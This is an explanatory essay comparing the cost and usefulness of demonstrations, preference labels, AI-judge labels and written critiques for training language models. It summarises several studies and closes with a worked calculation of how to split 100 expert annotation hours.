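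The exact split between demonstrations and labels may not matter much, however. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, ran similar experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights and looked for every split that scored within 10% of the best one. On most tasks, these splits covered 55–75% of the range from no demonstrations to all demonstrations. In maths, they generally covered more of that range as the researchers raised the price of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a label.

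This can fit with the finding that a bad division wastes thousands of examples, because once a model has plenty of data, thousands more may add only a few points. Wang and colleagues also found that a division that works well for a small model usually works well for a larger one. When they used the middle of the small model's range, the larger model came within 5% of its best score in 94% of cases. But they trained and tested each model on the same kind of task, so the division might matter more for a developer who wants broader skills.

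### Buying labels from a machine

Developers can also buy labels from an AI judge. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal sums on human and AI labels. They estimated the cost of a human label at $1.30. A pair of answers written by one model and labelled by another cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Nearly all of that paid for the judge, which compared each pair 32 times.

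$200 to $400 of AI data gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters most of the improvement they could get from such data. Human labels became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, when they overtook the AI data for two of the three models, and they never caught up on summaries. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

A little human data could even do harm. A judge preferred Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 human-labelled pairs. Returning to the starting level took about 6,000 pairs, which cost $7,800.

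The source of the human labels also mattered. One collection treated votes on Reddit comments as preferences, and training on it made all three models less helpful. Reddit users upvote jokes and early posts as well as good advice.

An AI judge scored all these models, so it may have favoured answers in the style of AI-written data. Its choices matched two of the researchers' choices about as often as the researchers matched each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task. The $1.30 price for a human label is a rough estimate from a different project. But a human label cost roughly 70 to 130 times as much as an AI one, so the estimate would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the result at small budgets.

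### How long feedback takes to give

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a model trained to answer questions by browsing the web. The project's contractors, most of them graduates, took about 15 minutes to give a demonstration and 10 minutes to compare two answers. A demonstration took only one and a half times as long as a comparison because the contractors had to read two long answers carefully before they could choose.

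Describing what is wrong with an answer adds little time once someone has read it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), workers either compared answers or marked errors in a single answer, such as false facts and missing information. Both tasks took about 6 minutes per question and paid $1.65. Workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall.

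*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports a similar result for difficult questions with long answers. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better of two answers, and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, to choose and also mark the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then used the marks to rewrite passages, so each comparison gave about ten training pairs instead of one. Ten pairs made from the same two answers overlap a lot, so a model probably doesn't learn ten times as much from them.

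A narrower question can be quicker to answer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators who compared robots on criteria they named themselves worked about 50% faster per label than annotators who gave one overall preference.

None of these tasks required a full written critique. Marking a false claim is quicker than explaining how to correct it, so the figures are best read as a lower limit on the time a good critique takes.

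Teachers have to make similar calculations. A teacher who has just read 30 essays has already done much of the work of giving feedback, so adding a sentence of advice to each may take little extra time. An hour of one-to-one tutoring takes an hour of staff time per pupil, compared with two minutes in a class of 30. Tutoring three pupils at once would take 20 minutes per pupil. The three would learn more in total than one pupil tutored alone, unless each pupil's gain fell by at least two-thirds.

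Classroom effect sizes don't account for the effort of giving feedback. Most of the evidence for explanations comes from software, where someone writes an explanation once and any number of pupils can read it. An annotator critiquing a model's answers has to write a new explanation for each one. If explanations take much longer to write than verdicts, their advantage per hour will be smaller than the classroom figures suggest.

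### When telling beats showing

The feedback that takes the least effort to give may be the hardest to learn from. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Show or tell?* with pairs of people playing a game. The learner steered a figure around a screen to collect coloured shapes, each worth plus or minus one point, and only the teacher could see the values. After each round, half of the teachers sent chat messages, while the others replayed the level as the learner watched. The simplest rule for the values used one feature, such as "blue is good", and the hardest combined colour, shape and fill. After ten rounds, learners had to give the value of each kind of object.

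Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners picked up more from language than from demonstration, and the gap grew as the rules got harder. Learners who only watched tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, someone whose teacher collected mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was.

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, learners taught through language did much worse when their teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours or shapes. These teachers had to describe where individual objects were. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what the learner sees. The earlier paper *Show or Tell?* (2020) also found that demonstrations are less precise than language but more robust when teacher and learner see different things.

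Teachers in the 2023 study found it easy to demonstrate even the harder rules, but their learners found it hard to work out what the demonstrations meant. With language, teachers and learners found the game about equally difficult. Demonstrations therefore save the teacher effort but make the learner work harder. That suits model training, where extra work for the model matters less than extra work for a person, as long as the model can work out the rule. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in neural networks that developed their own ways to teach one another. Demonstrations worked best on the simplest tasks, and language worked best on harder ones.

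What the teacher chooses to tell also matters. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction ("pick the spotted red one") or a description ("spots are worth +1"). The value of a message depends on how many patches of mushrooms the tourist will visit:

total value = value at this patch + (number of later patches × average value at each)

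Suppose an instruction is worth 2 points now and nothing later, while a description is worth 1 point now and 0.5 at each later patch. The instruction is better for a tourist who visits one patch, the two are equal over three patches, and the description is better over five, by 3 points to 2. The guides mostly gave instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more. Similarly, a critique that states a general rule should be worth the time it takes to write if the model will face many similar problems.

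### Learning from ordinary comments

In the mushroom game, people chose their messages from menus. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people write whatever they liked. Their program scored how positive or negative each comment was, then worked out which objects it was about. "The light-blue squares are high valued" raised the program's estimate for light-blue squares, and "Not a good move" lowered its estimates for whatever it had just collected.

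One version also assumed that people probably like what they mention without judging, and that what they don't mention probably doesn't matter. With live teachers, this version earned 42.8% of the available points on average. Human learners earned 44.3%, although they also saw their score after each round.

The researchers then gave the program only one kind of comment at a time and tested it on 100 new levels:

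| Kind of comment | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "I think Yellow is bad" | 58.2% |
| Praise or criticism | "Not a good move" | 50.4% |
| Better action | "Top left would have been better" | 31.7% |

Descriptions worked best, as explanations do in most reviews of classroom feedback. But comments that named a better action, the closest match to correct-answer feedback, did worse than simple verdicts. In this game, "top left" meant a corner with five different objects, so the learner couldn't tell which of them made it a good choice. Teachers rarely made such comments. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

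### Six kinds of feedback for simulated robots

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz and colleagues, makes the widest comparison. The researchers used ten simulated tasks, such as walking, swimming and driving on a motorway. For each task, they trained separate reward models on six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. Each description was the average reward for a group of similar situations. The researchers trained each reward model on about 10,000 pieces of feedback, then used it to train a new agent.

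Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. When Metz and colleagues added random errors, descriptions still worked well, while the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons became much less accurate. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from learning too much from tiny differences.

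Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The researchers either averaged the six reward models or gave more weight to those whose predictions were more certain. On one running task, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On a walking task, it did no better than the six kinds did on average, and sometimes worse.

The feedback came from programs that knew the true reward, so it took no human effort. A person could easily say which of two walks looks better, but could hardly give the exact average reward for a group of joint angles and speeds. Descriptions may therefore lose their advantage once human effort is counted.

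### How to divide 100 expert hours

No published study seems to compare demonstrations, labels and written critiques on one language model with human annotators and equal spending on each. Scheurer and colleagues came closest in 2023, but they compared results by number of posts instead of hours.

A calculation can at least show what such a study would need to measure. Suppose an expert has 100 hours to teach a model to solve a certain type of problem, and the model currently succeeds with probability s. These are the assumptions:

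- A demonstration takes 15 minutes. It can help only on problems the model would get wrong, and even then half of demonstrations teach it nothing new.
- A label takes 10 minutes. It helps only if exactly one of the two answers is right. Contractors for *WebGPT* agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. The 16% of wrong labels cancel out 16% of right ones, which leaves 68%.
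- A critique takes 11 minutes, slightly longer than a label. It helps only if the answer is wrong and the model can use the critique to fix it, with probability √s. A model that is right 4% of the time can use one critique in five, and a model that is right 25% of the time can use half.
- Each useful piece of feedback raises s by 0.3 percentage points.

The number of useful pieces per hour is then:

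demonstrations: 4 × 0.5 × (1 − s)

critiques: 5.45 × √s × (1 − s)

labels: 6 × 0.68 × 2s × (1 − s)

| Model's success rate | Useful demonstrations per hour | Useful critiques per hour | Useful labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At every point, the expert should give whichever kind is most useful per hour. That means demonstrations until the model succeeds 13% of the time, critiques until it reaches 45%, and labels after that. Changing the model's starting skill or the time per demonstration changes the best division:

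| Starting success rate | Minutes per demonstration | Hours on demonstrations | Hours on critiques | Hours on labels | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 37 | 23 | 40 | 68% |
| 3% | 15 | 19 | 52 | 29 | 62% |
| 3% | 30 | 1 | 76 | 23 | 58% |
| 25% | 10 | 8 | 23 | 69 | 81% |
| 25% | 15 or 30 | 0 | 32 | 68 | 81% |
| 50% | 10, 15 or 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 92% |

How long a demonstration takes matters a lot for the weakest model but not at all for the strongest. If each demonstration takes 15 minutes, the weakest model would reach 58% with critiques alone, 47% with demonstrations alone and only 26% with labels alone. Labels work so poorly because both answers in a pair are nearly always wrong at first, a version of the cold-start problem.

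The calculation probably undervalues labels because it leaves out the new answers a reward model could score. It also assumes that every kind of feedback transfers equally well to new problems.

The result depends most on how well the model can use critiques. If it could use only half as many as assumed, the best plan would include no critiques. The expert would spend 42 hours on demonstrations and then 58 on labels, which is the usual sequence for training a chatbot, and the weakest model would reach 57%. Before paying for thousands of critiques, a developer could therefore write a few dozen and count how often the model fixes its answer.
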